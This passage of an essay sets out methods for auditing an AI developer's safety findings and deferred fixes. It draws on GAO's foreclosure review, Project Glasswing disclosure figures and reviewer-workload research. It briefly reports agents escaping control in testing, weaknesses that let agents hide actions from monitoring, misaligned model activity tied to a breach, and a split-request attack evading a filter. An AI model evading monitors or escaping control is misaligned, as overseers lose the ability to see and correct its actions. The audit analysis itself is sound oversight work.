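American bank regulators faced a similar problem after the housing crash, with far more files. In 2010, staff at several mortgage servicers, the companies that collect home-loan payments, allegedly signed foreclosure documents without checking them. (In a foreclosure, a lender takes a home after missed payments.) In April 2011, the regulators ordered 14 servicers to hire outside consultants to find borrowers the servicers had harmed in 2009 and 2010. *Foreclosure Review* (2013), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes how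 the consultants chose which files to read.

About 4.3 million borrowers were eligible. The consultants had to read every file in a few categories and every file a borrower asked them to review, and they sampled other categories. Some files ran to more than 2,000 pages, so reading one could take 50 hours. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the two main regulators along with the Federal Reserve, reported that the consultants had finished 11,939 of 338,447 files slated for review by the end of May 2012 (OCC, 2012). By December, more than 800,000 files were slated for review.

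In January 2013 the regulators began replacing the review with a settlement. By then, the consultants for the first servicers to settle had finished about 14% of their files, and none had completed its samples. GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2014) reports that the OCC nevertheless estimated what the servicers might owe by applying the rate of harmful errors in the finished files, 6.5%, to the whole population. The estimate came to $1.2 billion.

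The finished files were a poor basis for an overall error rate, because each consultant had worked in a different order. One started with the sampled files, another with those that borrowers had asked about, and a third with requested reviews and pending foreclosures. Among the servicers with any finished reviews, the error rate ranged from 0% to 23.9%. The overall figure therefore depended partly on which files the consultants had reached. The OCC later lowered the figure to 4.2% after asking for new data, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, and the Federal Reserve put it at about 4.5%.

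Requested files were not consistently worse than the rest, so assuming that borrowers complain when something has gone wrong would not reliably correct for this. At one servicer, which GAO calls I, consultants found harmful errors in 18% to 26% of the requested files they finished, depending on the stage of the foreclosure, and in about 1% or less of the sampled ones. But at servicer G, they found such errors in 19% to 25% of the sampled files and fewer than 1% of the requested ones. These rates are preliminary, and the samples concentrated on categories that the consultants thought risky. Still, adjusting the results on the assumption that requested files were worse would have made the estimate for servicer G less accurate. The same problem applies to publicised fixes. They are probably better than the others, but an auditor can't estimate how probable that is without testing some of the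 others.

Regulators told GAO that they had designed the sampling to find as many harmed borrowers as possible, not to measure an error rate. That is a reasonable defence, since it makes sense to search where errors are likely. GAO thought one design could have served both purposes if it had included a baseline sample, drawn at random from all eligible files. Regulators could then have estimated the total number of harmed borrowers and compared it with the number the consultants had found. Most consultants did draw such a sample, but regulators had not required it, and the samples were not designed to measure the error rate.

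An auditor of safety findings can use the same method. Suppose specialists regrade a random 100 of the 900 deferred findings and decide that five are critical. The auditor would then estimate that the backlog contains about 45 critical findings, although anything from roughly 15 to 100 would be consistent with the sample. If the developer had listed only ten deferred findings as critical, it would probably have missed most of the critical ones.

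GAO also objected to the regulators' criterion for stopping. Federal Reserve staff expected consultants to continue until their sampling found no more errors. But a run of clean files would not have shown that the consultants had found most of the errors unless they had read a large majority of the files. The consultants also had different rules for when to look further. GAO describes one who would have investigated a category after a single error in the sample and another who would have waited for five. An AI developer whose testers have stopped finding bad fixes similarly can't be sure that they have found most of them, because the testers may be looking in the wrong places.

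The regulators' settlement was still fairly sound. The servicers agreed to pay $3.9 billion in cash. GAO recalculated the likely compensation using error rates from 0.6% to 23.9% and got between $0.3 billion and $3.7 billion, so the settlement exceeded even its highest estimate. A decision can be sound despite a bad estimate if it leaves enough room for error. An AI developer could similarly restrict a model as if all its ungraded findings were critical. But nearly all the borrowers received money because of the category their loan fell into, and most never learned whether the servicer had harmed them.

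The comparison with AI findings is imperfect, and it makes the four-step argument look stronger than it is. Each unread foreclosure file recorded something the servicer had already done, rightly or wrongly, so it was more like an untested fix than a deferred one. The regulators were projecting from checked work to unchecked work of the same kind, and even that was unreliable. The developer has to project from its fixes to its deferrals, which are a different kind of decision.

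### When the visible fixes count for more

The argument has better versions, and each would be convincing with the right evidence.

#### Fixing the worst defects first

A developer may reply that it rightly fixed the most dangerous defects first, and that these few findings accounted for most of the risk. Suppose each of the 40 publicised defects was 100 times as harmful as each of the 900 deferred ones. Leaving aside the other 60 closed findings, the 40 fixes would have removed 82% of the total risk. A headline of "4% fixed" would then be quite unfair to the developer.

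The reply depends on the grades being right. If 42 of the deferred findings are as harmful as the publicised ones, which a clean draw of 60 can't rule out, the 40 fixes have removed only 44% of the risk. After a clean draw of 300, the auditor would have to allow for at most seven such findings, and the fixes would have removed at least 71% of the risk. These harm scores are invented, and real ones would be rough, but a developer that wants credit for fixing the worst defects first needs a larger check of the findings it deferred.

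The audit also needs evidence about how defects combine. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent combined two security flaws with an attack on the model. A developer that grades each flaw separately could rate every part of a serious attack as minor and put off fixing all of them.

The foreclosure regulators also decided in advance which cases were likely to be the worst. The Federal Reserve explains that consultants had to review every file in certain categories because those borrowers "were believed to be more likely to have suffered financial injury". The belief was plausible, but GAO found that the regulators had no clear way to check whether the consultants had identified the right categories. In separate data on loan modifications, GAO found that servicers were more likely to cancel trial modifications for missing documents when borrowers were Hispanic or Asian than when they were white. GAO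 did not claim that servicer errors explained this difference, but it suggested that there might be risky groups that no one had listed.

#### The visible cases may be the hardest

Defects sometimes become public because they are hard to fix. A jailbreak that survives three attempted repairs will attract more attention than one that an engineer fixes in an afternoon. If the 40 publicised fixes were the hardest, the sample would be biased towards failures, and if all 40 held, the 60 easier ones should have done at least as well.

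To support this, the developer could have someone rate the difficulty of all 100 fixes without knowing which ones it had publicised. This would help but not be enough, because the hard cases may also have had the best engineers. The auditor should also test a random sample of the 60 quiet fixes. If 20 are tested and all pass, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most six of the 60 are defective, and therefore that at least 94 of the 100 closed findings have sound fixes. That would vindicate the developer on its closed findings but not on the deferred ones, since a company can be good at hard repairs and still misjudge which defects can wait.

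#### A process that someone has tested

The most promising reply is that an auditor can draw conclusions about findings that no one examined individually if the company sends every finding through the same grading, the same review and the same approval of deferrals, and the auditor has tested those steps. Auditors of all kinds rely on controls that they have seen work, because nobody can test everything.

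The developer would first have to show that all its fixes go through a single process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides the company's safeguards by stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for models in internal use, and protections against misuse and misalignment at scale for released models. This division is sensible, but it means that a fix to ChatGPT and a fix to a research sandbox may go through different checks, so a good record of fixing one is weak evidence about the other.

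Next, the auditor needs evidence that staff follow the process when nobody is watching, which a written policy can't provide. In 2014 GAO found that bank regulators were verifying servicers' policies for preventing foreclosures but not testing how they were carried out. An auditor of AI fixes would do better to follow a random sample of ordinary findings from the first entry to the decision to defer. OpenAI's embedded assessors might be able to do this for some findings. According to ITPro, they can get access to source code, monitoring systems and technical documentation, and can talk to the responsible engineers, depending on what each evaluation needs.

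A more direct method is to plant errors. With senior management's agreement, the auditor could enter 20 findings with grades that are plainly too low and see whether the company's reviewers correct them. If they correct all 20, the process probably misses fewer than 14% of errors like those. This limit is loose, and subtle errors will be harder to catch than the planted ones, but the test at least measures the step that the backlog depends on.

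Evidence of this kind could support the third step of the argument, but that support would come from the random findings and the planted errors, and the publicised fixes would add very little.

### How wording stretches a result

A write-up of the audit of the 40 fixes could accurately state that "all the fixes we tested held", although this leaves out how many were tested and who chose them. "The findings have been addressed" is a much broader claim, even though it sounds similar. "The findings" covers all 1,000, and "addressed" can mean repaired, postponed or discussed in a meeting. The sentence also doesn't identify who did the work or who checked it.

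| Statement | What would make it true | What readers may believe |
|---|---|---|
| "All the fixes we tested held" | 40 chosen fixes passed | A fair selection of fixes passed |
| "The company's fixes are effective" | Nearly all 100 fixes work | Most known defects are gone |
| "The findings have been addressed" | Someone has made some decision about each of the 1,000 | All the known defects are gone |
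| "The backlog is under control" | The 900 deferrals are justified, correctly graded and safely contained | The same |

Only the first of these follows from the audit. The third is especially risky because, if challenged, the company could defend it by pointing out that a deferral is a way of addressing something.

In response to California's lawsuit, an OpenAI spokesman said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort to understand and address misaligned model activity", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The statement describes effort, and would be true even if none of the repairs worked. A press statement doesn't have to meet the standards of an audit report, but an auditor who used the same phrase wouldn't be certifying any particular result.

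A careful statement can also lose its limits as people repeat it. One of the weaknesses that METR and Redwood Research found in their pilot at OpenAI could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times article gives two limits on OpenAI's claim about its patches. The claim covers only production safeguards, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI repaired any weaknesses elsewhere, and the evaluators had not verified it. The AI-generated summary above the article includes the claim but doesn't mention that it was unverified, so someone who reads only the summary will be more reassured than someone who reads the article.

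Critics also overstate results. Bonta's office describes the Hugging Face breach as "one of at least 80 cyber incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the number comes from OpenAI, which told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. An auditor would have to find out what counted as an incident before using the number to condemn the company or to calculate what share of the incidents it had dealt with.

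An audit opinion can prevent much of this by putting each limit in the same sentence as the claim, or right beside it. For the invented register, it might read:

On 1 October the company's register contained 1,000 findings, of which the company had closed 100 and deferred 900 without yet making fixes. We tested the fixes for 40 closed findings that the company had publicised, which were not a random sample. All 40 passed the tests described in the annex on the version of the model that customers were using in October, and our conclusions about them apply only to that version. We did not test the other 60 fixes and do not know how many of them work. We also drew 60 of the deferred findings at random and graded their severity without seeing the company's grades. We would not have graded any of them higher than the company did. If our own grading is right, we can say with 95% confidence that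 the company has graded no more than 42 of the 900 too low, but any of those could be serious. We give no opinion on whether the backlog is under control, because we did not examine whether the company had good reasons to defer these findings, whether its temporary safeguards work, or whether the register is complete.

The company will want a shorter statement for its website. It could write, "Of our 1,000 known findings, auditors tested 40 that we had chosen to publicise, and all 40 fixes worked." If the company would rather say that the findings have been addressed, the auditor should refuse to let it attach the audit firm's name to that claim.

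## How to audit the fixes that were put off

The auditor has to judge the 900 deferred findings mostly from files, and establish whether those files were accurate when written and still are.

Delaying a fix can be the right decision, because a rushed retraining run may undo older fixes and a hasty patch may fail. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a report on the company's search for flaws in other people's software, says that some people who maintain open-source software asked for reports to come more slowly because they needed more time to design patches. A reason like that can justify a delay, provided someone wrote it down, set an end date and protected users in the meantime.

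### What the file must contain

| Entry in the file | What the auditor checks | A sign of neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for waiting | Whether it was true then and still is | The same sentence appears in dozens of files |
| Severity | Whether specialists who can't see the grade agree with it | Nobody has reviewed the grade since a more capable model came out |
| Named owner | Whether that person knows of the finding and can get it fixed | The owner left the company in spring |
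| Expiry date | What happened to earlier deferrals when they expired | They stayed open and nobody made a new decision |
| Compensating control | Whether it limits the harm in practice | It protects a different product |
| Evidence for the control | Whether the test used the current model | The test is older than the model |

The auditor should count a deferral as unjustified if its file is missing, just as a sampled fix counts as a failure if nobody can test it.

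In a hypothetical file on the split request, the manager writes that they deferred the fix on 3 March because the retraining will go into a new model in June. The deferral expires on 30 June, and until then an employee reviews accounts used to ask many chemistry questions.

The training schedule from March shows a new model in June, so the reason was true. But it only explains why the retraining has to wait. An engineer tells the auditor that the filter could have scored whole conversations after about two weeks' work, and the file contains no reason for putting that off.

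The manager knows about the finding and can assign engineers to it. To check whether the company acts on expiry dates, the auditor randomly samples 40 earlier deferrals whose dates have passed. The company had fixed the defect in 22 cases and renewed the deferral in 10 after a fresh review. In the other 8 it had done neither, so the date had no effect in one case out of five.

The control needs a live test. Over several weeks, without telling the reviewer, the auditor opens 60 accounts that send split requests, spread evenly over the days of the week. The reviewer flags 40 of the 43 weekday accounts and 2 of the 17 weekend ones. The median delay is nine hours, while the attack takes fifteen minutes. So even on weekdays, the control finds people who already have the instructions. It may still be worth keeping, since the company can ban them and perhaps alert the police, but it doesn't prevent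 the harm that made the finding serious.

On this evidence, the developer can defend putting off the retraining but not the filter, so the register needs a separate entry for each.

The auditor should also count how many deferrals depend on the same control. If 30 files name the same reviewer as the control, all 30 deferred fixes lose that protection when she goes on holiday, and an auditor who tests each file separately would miss this.

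### Extensions and downgrades

One extension proves little, since models ship late and engineers fall ill. But a series of extensions can add up to a delay that nobody would have approved at the start. After four extensions of 30 days, a finding is 120 days past its first deadline, although each approver agreed to only one more month. The auditor should measure the delay from the original deadline and read the reasons for the extensions in order. If the company first blamed a model release in June, then a staff shortage, and then said the defect was unimportant, it probably never had a plan to fix it.

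It also matters when someone granted the extension. If the approval is dated a week after the deadline, the company had already missed the deadline, and the approval only makes the record look better.

Downgrades are harder to judge because many are correct. A tester may learn, for example, that an attack works only on a product with ten users. An auditor can detect bad practice from the timing. Suppose a company must fix high-severity findings within 90 days, and during one year its staff downgraded 40 of them to medium before the deadline. If the timing were unrelated to the deadline, about 6 of the 40 downgrades would fall in the last two weeks, but the auditor finds 22.

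That is far too many to be chance, but it could be innocent if teams only look at a finding again when a reminder arrives. In that case, some of the late reviews should have raised a grade, and the files should contain new evidence. The auditor can also ask specialists to regrade the 22 findings without seeing either grade. If they put 15 back at high, the company has been meeting its deadlines by changing the grades.

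### Measuring a backlog

Files have to be read one at a time, so auditors also use measures of the whole backlog. The simplest compares inflow with outflow:

backlog at the end = backlog at the start + new findings + reopened findings − closures

The register needs a separate count for each way of closing a finding, because the total number of closures can hide a low repair rate. Suppose a company starts a quarter with 900 open findings, adds 120 new ones, reopens 15 and closes 125, ending with 910. Closures are nearly keeping up. But if engineers repaired only 40 of the 125, and staff closed the other 85 as duplicates, mistakes or defects the company will not fix, then repairs are running at a third of the rate of new findings. The auditor should sample the closures that involved no repair. Closing a true duplicate does no harm, provided the entry that remains covers both reports.

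The age of open findings is more informative when the auditor splits it by severity. A median of 60 days for the whole backlog could hide a critical finding that has been open for two years. The median can also fall while the backlog gets worse, because many new findings bring it down. It is better to count how many findings in each grade are past their deadline, using the grade and date first recorded for each defect. Otherwise, downgrading a finding or entering an old defect again would restart its deadline.

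Reopened findings are evidence of whether earlier closures were sound. If a company closed 200 findings in the first quarter and reopened 30 of them within six months, at least 15% of the closures were premature or involved fixes that did not last. If it reopened none, the fixes may have held, nobody may have retested them, or staff may have recorded each recurrence as a new finding. To tell these apart, the auditor can compare a sample of new findings with old closed ones.

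### Why the repair time of closed findings misleads

Companies like to publish a median repair time, and they usually calculate it from only the findings they have closed. Suppose a developer opened 100 findings 180 days ago. It has fixed 20 of them, at a median of 10 days, and the other 80 are still open. Reporting a median repair time of 10 days would be badly misleading, because that figure leaves out the 80 open findings. The median for all 100 lies between the 50th and 51st shortest repair times. Both of those findings are still open, so the true median is more than 180 days, though nobody can yet say how much more.

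The measure also makes the developer look worse for repairing old findings. If the developer now repairs 21 of the 80 old findings, it will have closed 41 in total, and the middle one by repair time will be an old one. The published median will jump from 10 days to more than 180 in the same week that the backlog shrinks by about a quarter.

A fairer figure is the share of findings fixed within a set time of being opened, which here is 20% within 180 days. When findings have different opening dates, auditors can use a method that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. The method treats an open finding as evidence that the repair takes at least as long as the finding has been open.

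For example, an auditor can estimate the share of findings still open after 180 days in two steps. Suppose a developer has 100 findings from 180 days ago and 100 from 30 days ago. In their first 30 days, it fixed 15 of the older group and 25 of the newer, so 160 of 200, or 80%, were still open on day 30. Only the older group can be tracked beyond that, and the developer fixed 17 of its remaining 85 findings by day 180, leaving 80% of them open. Multiplying 80% by 80% gives an estimate that 64% of findings are still open after 180 days. This assumes that after day 30 the developer will fix the newer findings at the same rate as the older ones, which would be wrong if it had fixed the easy ones first or had since lost half its engineers.

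### Project Glasswing

Anthropic publishes figures on one very large backlog. Since April 2026, in Project Glasswing, it has given partner organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is good at finding security flaws, and has itself used Claude models to search open-source software for them. The flaws below are in other people's software, and the maintainers, many of them volunteers, decide whether and when to patch them. A low share of fixes is therefore no evidence of how Anthropic treats safety defects in its own models. The figures are useful because they show that the same record can seem to prove more or less depending on what one counts.

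On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after that review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without an independent check | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

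Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone checked it. Anthropic also keeps a ledger of findings it has reported or plans to report, which had 7,349 entries on the same date. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives a breakdown of those entries by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws: 217 fixed, 4,866 reported but not fixed, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn.

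VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the 217 fixes with the 37,966 candidates and calls the result "a staggering failure". Anthropic had not responded to Poireault's request for comment when his article appeared, but its dashboard supports a different reading.

| Question | Calculation | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the model's raw output does the ledger mark as fixed? | 217 of 37,966 | 0.6% |
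| How much of the ledger is fixed, leaving out duplicates and withdrawals? | 217 of 5,276 | 4.1% |
| How many reported findings does the ledger mark as fixed? | 217 of 5,083 | 4.3% |
| How many reported findings have maintainers patched, by the dashboard's count? | 629 of 5,087 | 12.4% |

The 0.6% figure shows how far the whole effort has got. It is an unfair measure of repair, because most candidates have never reached anyone who could repair them and some are not flaws at all. The maintainers' progress has to be measured as a share of the findings they have received.

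These figures don't show what share of confirmed flaws maintainers have fixed. More than three in five findings were reported without an independent check, so Poireault goes too far in describing all 5,276 live ledger entries as validated. Anthropic does not say how many of the 629 patches were for findings that firms had reviewed. If all of them were, maintainers would have fixed 34% of the 1,862 reviewed findings, but the real share could be far lower.

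#### Two counts of the same fixes

The gap between 217 and 629 matters more than the choice of denominator. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, treats the 217 as the part of the 629 also marked "fixed" in the ledger. He runs an AI flaw-finding service, so he isn't neutral either, but he checked VulnCheck's figures against the dashboard and found the individual numbers correct but their interpretation doubtful.

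The gap already existed in September, when Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard. Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a patch before it publishes full details, which might explain some of the gap but can't easily explain all of it. By 2 November, the 45 days had passed for all 421 patches, and the ledger still showed only 217. Anthropic's glossary defines "patched upstream" but not "fixed". An auditor would ask for the 412 findings that appear in one count but not the other, and check a random sample of them in the projects' own code.

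VulnCheck's claim that Anthropic recorded "just 15 additional fixes" since September holds only for the ledger. The dashboard's count rose by 208. Both figures count existing patches, but neither Anthropic nor VulnCheck reports testing whether the patches work, so in audit terms the defects are closed but unverified.

In its ledger, Anthropic uses "duplicate" for a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of its own, and "withdrawn" for a flaw that others already knew about. VulnCheck therefore also misreads the rise in duplicates, from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November, as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first while Anthropic's reports wait. The duplicates do show that Anthropic had been overstating the number of flaws it had reported, and that some maintainers probably received the same bug twice. After Anthropic removed the duplicates and some withdrawn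 findings, three of its totals were lower in November than in October. Anthropic explained this publicly, as a developer should when its backlog shrinks without a repair.

#### More reports than patches

*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a copy of the dashboard's text posted to a security mailing list on 23 May, recorded 1,596 reported flaws. By November the total was 5,087, an increase of 3,491. Maintainers had patched 629 since the project began, so the number of unpatched flaws must have grown by at least 2,862. At the pace of the last two months, maintainers would need between three and four years to patch the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic reported no more.

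The main point of the criticism still holds after the corrections. Anthropic itself wrote in May that progress was now limited by verifying, disclosing and patching flaws, rather than by finding them.

Another backlog is mostly missing from the ledger. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 reviewed findings had reached maintainers. The other 4,147 include some duplicates and already known flaws, since Anthropic counts both as valid. But Anthropic also says it lacks the capacity to report many confirmed bugs, and the ledger listed only 193 findings awaiting a report. In a deferral file, lack of capacity would count as a reason for the delay, and the auditor would then look for an owner, a date and some protection for the software's users.

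#### How the checked findings were chosen

By May, Claude had rated 6,202 candidates as high or critical. The outside firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,094 (62.4%) were real and at least high in severity. Anthropic applied that rate to all 6,202 and estimated that it was on track to have found nearly 3,900 such flaws. It said the estimate assumed that the rate would hold, but it did not say how it had chosen the 1,752 candidates.

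If the checked flaws were a random sample, the estimate is very good, with a 95% range of about 3,750 to 3,990. If the firms began with the flaws that were easiest to reproduce, the remaining 4,450 could be much less likely to hold up. If those held up at half the rate of the checked flaws, the total would be about 2,500. A large sample does not correct for this bias. A random 100 from the unchecked 4,450 would have given their rate to within about ten percentage points, and would have improved the projection more than another thousand picked for convenience.

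Later figures show how strong selection can be. In November, Anthropic compared Claude's grades with the firms' for 1,868 findings. The firms agreed with 96% of the 1,430 high or critical grades Claude had given. In May, they had agreed with only 69% of Claude's high or critical grades on findings they confirmed as real. Claude may have become better at grading, but the November comparison covers only findings in the ledger. Anthropic reports high and critical findings first, so a finding that a firm had downgraded to medium was less likely to be included.

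Garrity found that, among the findings both Claude and the maintainers had graded by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic replies that maintainers apply rules particular to their own projects. That is true, but maintainers also know best how people use their software.

Firms confirmed 94.2% of the reviewed findings as real, but this rate has similar limits. It covers 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates, about 17%. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a service that, since October, has also let projects request reports that no person has reviewed. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, looked at 34 reports from Anthropic. According to VulnCheck, he rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed 6 as low in severity and had yet to decide on 9. VulnCheck thinks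 this casts doubt on the 94.2%. These results are a reason for caution about unreviewed reports, but one project's experience with such reports can't refute a rate for reviewed ones.

#### Two weeks to patch

The May report also contains a real example of a misleading repair time. Anthropic wrote that a high- or critical-severity bug takes two weeks to patch on average. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 such bugs it had reported. Anthropic does not say which bugs it averaged, but an unpatched bug has no repair time, so the average probably covers some or all of the 75. The other 455 were still open, many of them for only a few weeks. Because fewer than half of the bugs had been patched, the median repair time for all 530 was unknown.

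Anthropic gave sensible reasons for the low number: most reports were recent, some maintainers patch without announcing it, and many maintainers were overloaded. For the same reasons, it is too early to quote an average.

#### Deadlines and a public ledger

Anthropic's policy is to publish a flaw after a set deadline, whether or not a patch exists, to press maintainers to act and let users protect themselves. Until the end of 2026, the deadline is 90 days, with a 14-day extension for maintainers who are making progress and wider exceptions in unusual cases. In June, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) reported ten findings that had passed 90 days without publication and another 168 that would do so within a month.

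In November, Anthropic announced shorter disclosure deadlines. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets them at 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, starting with flaws reported in January 2027. At the same time, Anthropic gave maintainers 30 more days on serious bugs that were already past the old deadline, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026).

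There is a good argument for the extra time, because publishing the details of an unpatched flaw helps attackers. But it was given to a whole class of findings at once, after the deadline, so an auditor would want to read the individual files. A shorter deadline also won't give volunteers more time to work on fixes. The new policy excludes findings that no person has reviewed, which in November made up 63% of all the findings Anthropic had reported.

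The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in June, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking for trust. The ledger partly addresses this complaint. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the finding's full description. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but if Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and see whether the text has changed. Anthropic also promises never to remove a hash.

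An AI developer could do the same with its own register. Outsiders could then count the entries and notice if one disappeared, without learning how to exploit an open defect. But this method can't reveal a defect that the developer never entered. The dates may also be unreliable, since in Anthropic's ledger the date beside each hash comes from the company's own records and may be earlier than the day the company computed the hash. To rely on the entries' ages, an auditor would need copies that an outsider had saved at the time.

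### What Anthropic has reported about its own systems

An AI developer repairing its own defects should be faster than Glasswing's maintainers. In three weeks last spring, businesses used one of Anthropic's products to patch more than 2,100 flaws, and Anthropic attributed the speed largely to the businesses fixing their own code. A developer has the same advantage with its own infrastructure, but fixing a defect in a model's behaviour usually takes more than a code change.

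EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (30 November 2026) reports the company's claim but doesn't say how many issues Anthropic found, how many are still open or how serious they are. The backlog is small if Anthropic found 18,500 issues, but if it found 60,000, most are still unfixed and the 18,000 may have been the easy ones. An auditor would first ask for the number still open, by original severity and date of discovery, then draw a random sample of those and ask for the files.

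## How volume weakens review

Anyone who checked Anthropic's 18,000 fixes had limited time to do it. Suppose the reviewers at a smaller developer have 150 hours a week between them. If engineers submit 200 fixes a week, the reviewers have an average of 45 minutes for each. If the engineers start working with AI agents and submit 600 a week, that average falls to 15 minutes.

The time left for checking shrinks even faster. A reviewer may need ten minutes to open the ticket, read what went wrong and find the test records. That leaves 35 minutes for checking at the lower volume and five at the higher one. In five minutes she can confirm that the original split-request conversation now ends in a refusal, which the engineer has already checked.

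### How reviewers save time

Reviewers can save time by reading the author's summary of a fix instead of the fix itself, but they will then tend to miss whatever the author missed, because the summary describes the tests that the author thought of. They can also pass the reading to AI agents, as the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach did despite the agents' poorer judgment.

Approving a fix takes one click, while objecting to it might take 90 minutes, because the reviewer has to demonstrate the problem, argue with the engineer and check the second version. In that time she could review two other fixes if she spends 45 minutes on each, or six if she spends 15. A reviewer who would have questioned a doubtful fix in a quiet week may therefore let it pass in a busy one, without deciding to lower her standards. Some teams might also let a fix through automatically if nobody objects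 within, say, two days, so in a busy week a fix could pass without anyone having opened the ticket.

Many people also do the easy items first. Clearing ten small fixes in a morning shortens the list but leaves the hard ones for whatever time remains at the end of the week. An average of 15 minutes per fix can hide a dangerous fix that needed two hours and got 20 minutes.

Suppose one fix in ten is faulty, and reviewers catch 80% of the faulty ones when they have 45 minutes per fix but only 50% when they have 15. If they review 200 fixes at 45 minutes each, 20 are faulty and 4 get through. If they review 600 at 15 minutes each, 60 are faulty and 30 get through, which is seven and a half times as many faulty fixes for three times the volume. The reviewers also object to only 5% of fixes instead of 8%, so a manager who looked at that rate alone might think the engineers' work had improved.

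### Queues and closure targets

Reviewers who refuse to hurry will have a queue, and it becomes very long before they reach full capacity. In the simplest model, fixes arrive at random at an average rate of λ a week, and the review team, treated as one person, can finish an average of μ a week, with review times that also vary at random. Over a long period, the queue must grow from k fixes to k + 1 as often as it shrinks from k + 1 to k. If P(k) is the share of the time that the queue holds k fixes, then

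λ × P(k) = μ × P(k + 1)

Each length is therefore ρ = λ/μ times as common as the length just below it. Averaging over all possible lengths gives a mean of

ρ / (1 − ρ)

fixes in the queue, including the one under review. If the team can finish 200 fixes a week, 160 arrivals a week produce an average queue of 4. With 180 arrivals it is 9, with 190 it is 19, and with 198 it is 99. The reason is that reviewers can't save up the idle hours of a quiet week for a busy one. Above 200, the queue never settles, and 210 arrivals a week would add about 520 unreviewed fixes in a year. Real fixes often arrive in bursts before a release, which makes the queue longer still.

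Managers can nearly clear such a queue by making each review slightly shorter. If the team cuts the average review from 45 minutes to 40, it can finish 225 fixes a week, and the queue shrinks from 99 to about 7. Nobody is likely to notice the missing five minutes, so the team can cut five more the next time the queue builds up.

Targets for closing findings also encourage quick approval. Suppose each reviewer has to close 50 findings a week. A reviewer who spends three hours on the split request, breaks the fix and sends it back has closed nothing, while a colleague who approves it in ten minutes has closed one finding. If the fix later fails and someone records the failure as a new finding, the colleague may get to close that too. A developer that wants to keep the target should at least count a well-founded rejection as finished work and subtract any closure that later has to be reopened.

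### Patent examiners, food inspectors and drug reviewers

Researchers have measured how time pressure affects several kinds of official reviewer. These officials judge the work of outsiders, so they may find it easier to object than reviewers of safety fixes, who share an office with the fix's author.

#### Patents

The US patent office gives examiners fewer hours per application as it promotes them. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, followed individual examiners through these promotions. According to the patent law blog Written Description (2014), their data covered 1.4 million applications that the office dealt with between 2002 and 2012, and the promotions roughly halved the time allowed per application.

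Wasserman, in *Responses to Questions for the Record*, told the US Senate that patent examiners at level 14 of the pay scale had a grant rate 13% to 29% higher than the same examiners had at level 7. At level 14 they also searched less for earlier inventions that might show an application was not new, and were less likely to make time-consuming rejections. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) gives only the 29% figure, the top of that range.

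Earlier researchers had also found that senior examiners grant more patents, but the blog Written Description points out that those examiners might have lost touch with the latest science or grown too sympathetic to applicants. According to the blog, the newer results make lack of time by far the most likely cause. Promotion can still change more than an examiner's hours, since a newly promoted examiner may feel more confident about granting. The drop in searching is harder to explain by confidence, and it matters most for safety fixes, because a reviewer who stops looking for other ways to trigger a defect will approve more bad fixes.

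#### Food safety

In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel analysed thousands of food-safety inspections. The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants* reports that inspectors cited 3.2% fewer violations with each further inspection in a day, and 5.1% fewer when an inspection was likely to run past their usual finishing time. Ibanez and Toffel also found that inspectors cited more violations after inspecting a worse establishment. This suggests that an inspector's strictness depends partly on what happened earlier that day, so the decline over the day may not simply reflect inspectors visiting the dirtiest kitchens first.

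These effects are small. By the fourth inspection of the day, the 3.2% adds up to about 9% fewer violations. For reviewers of safety fixes, fatigue is probably a smaller problem than having a third of the time.

#### Drugs

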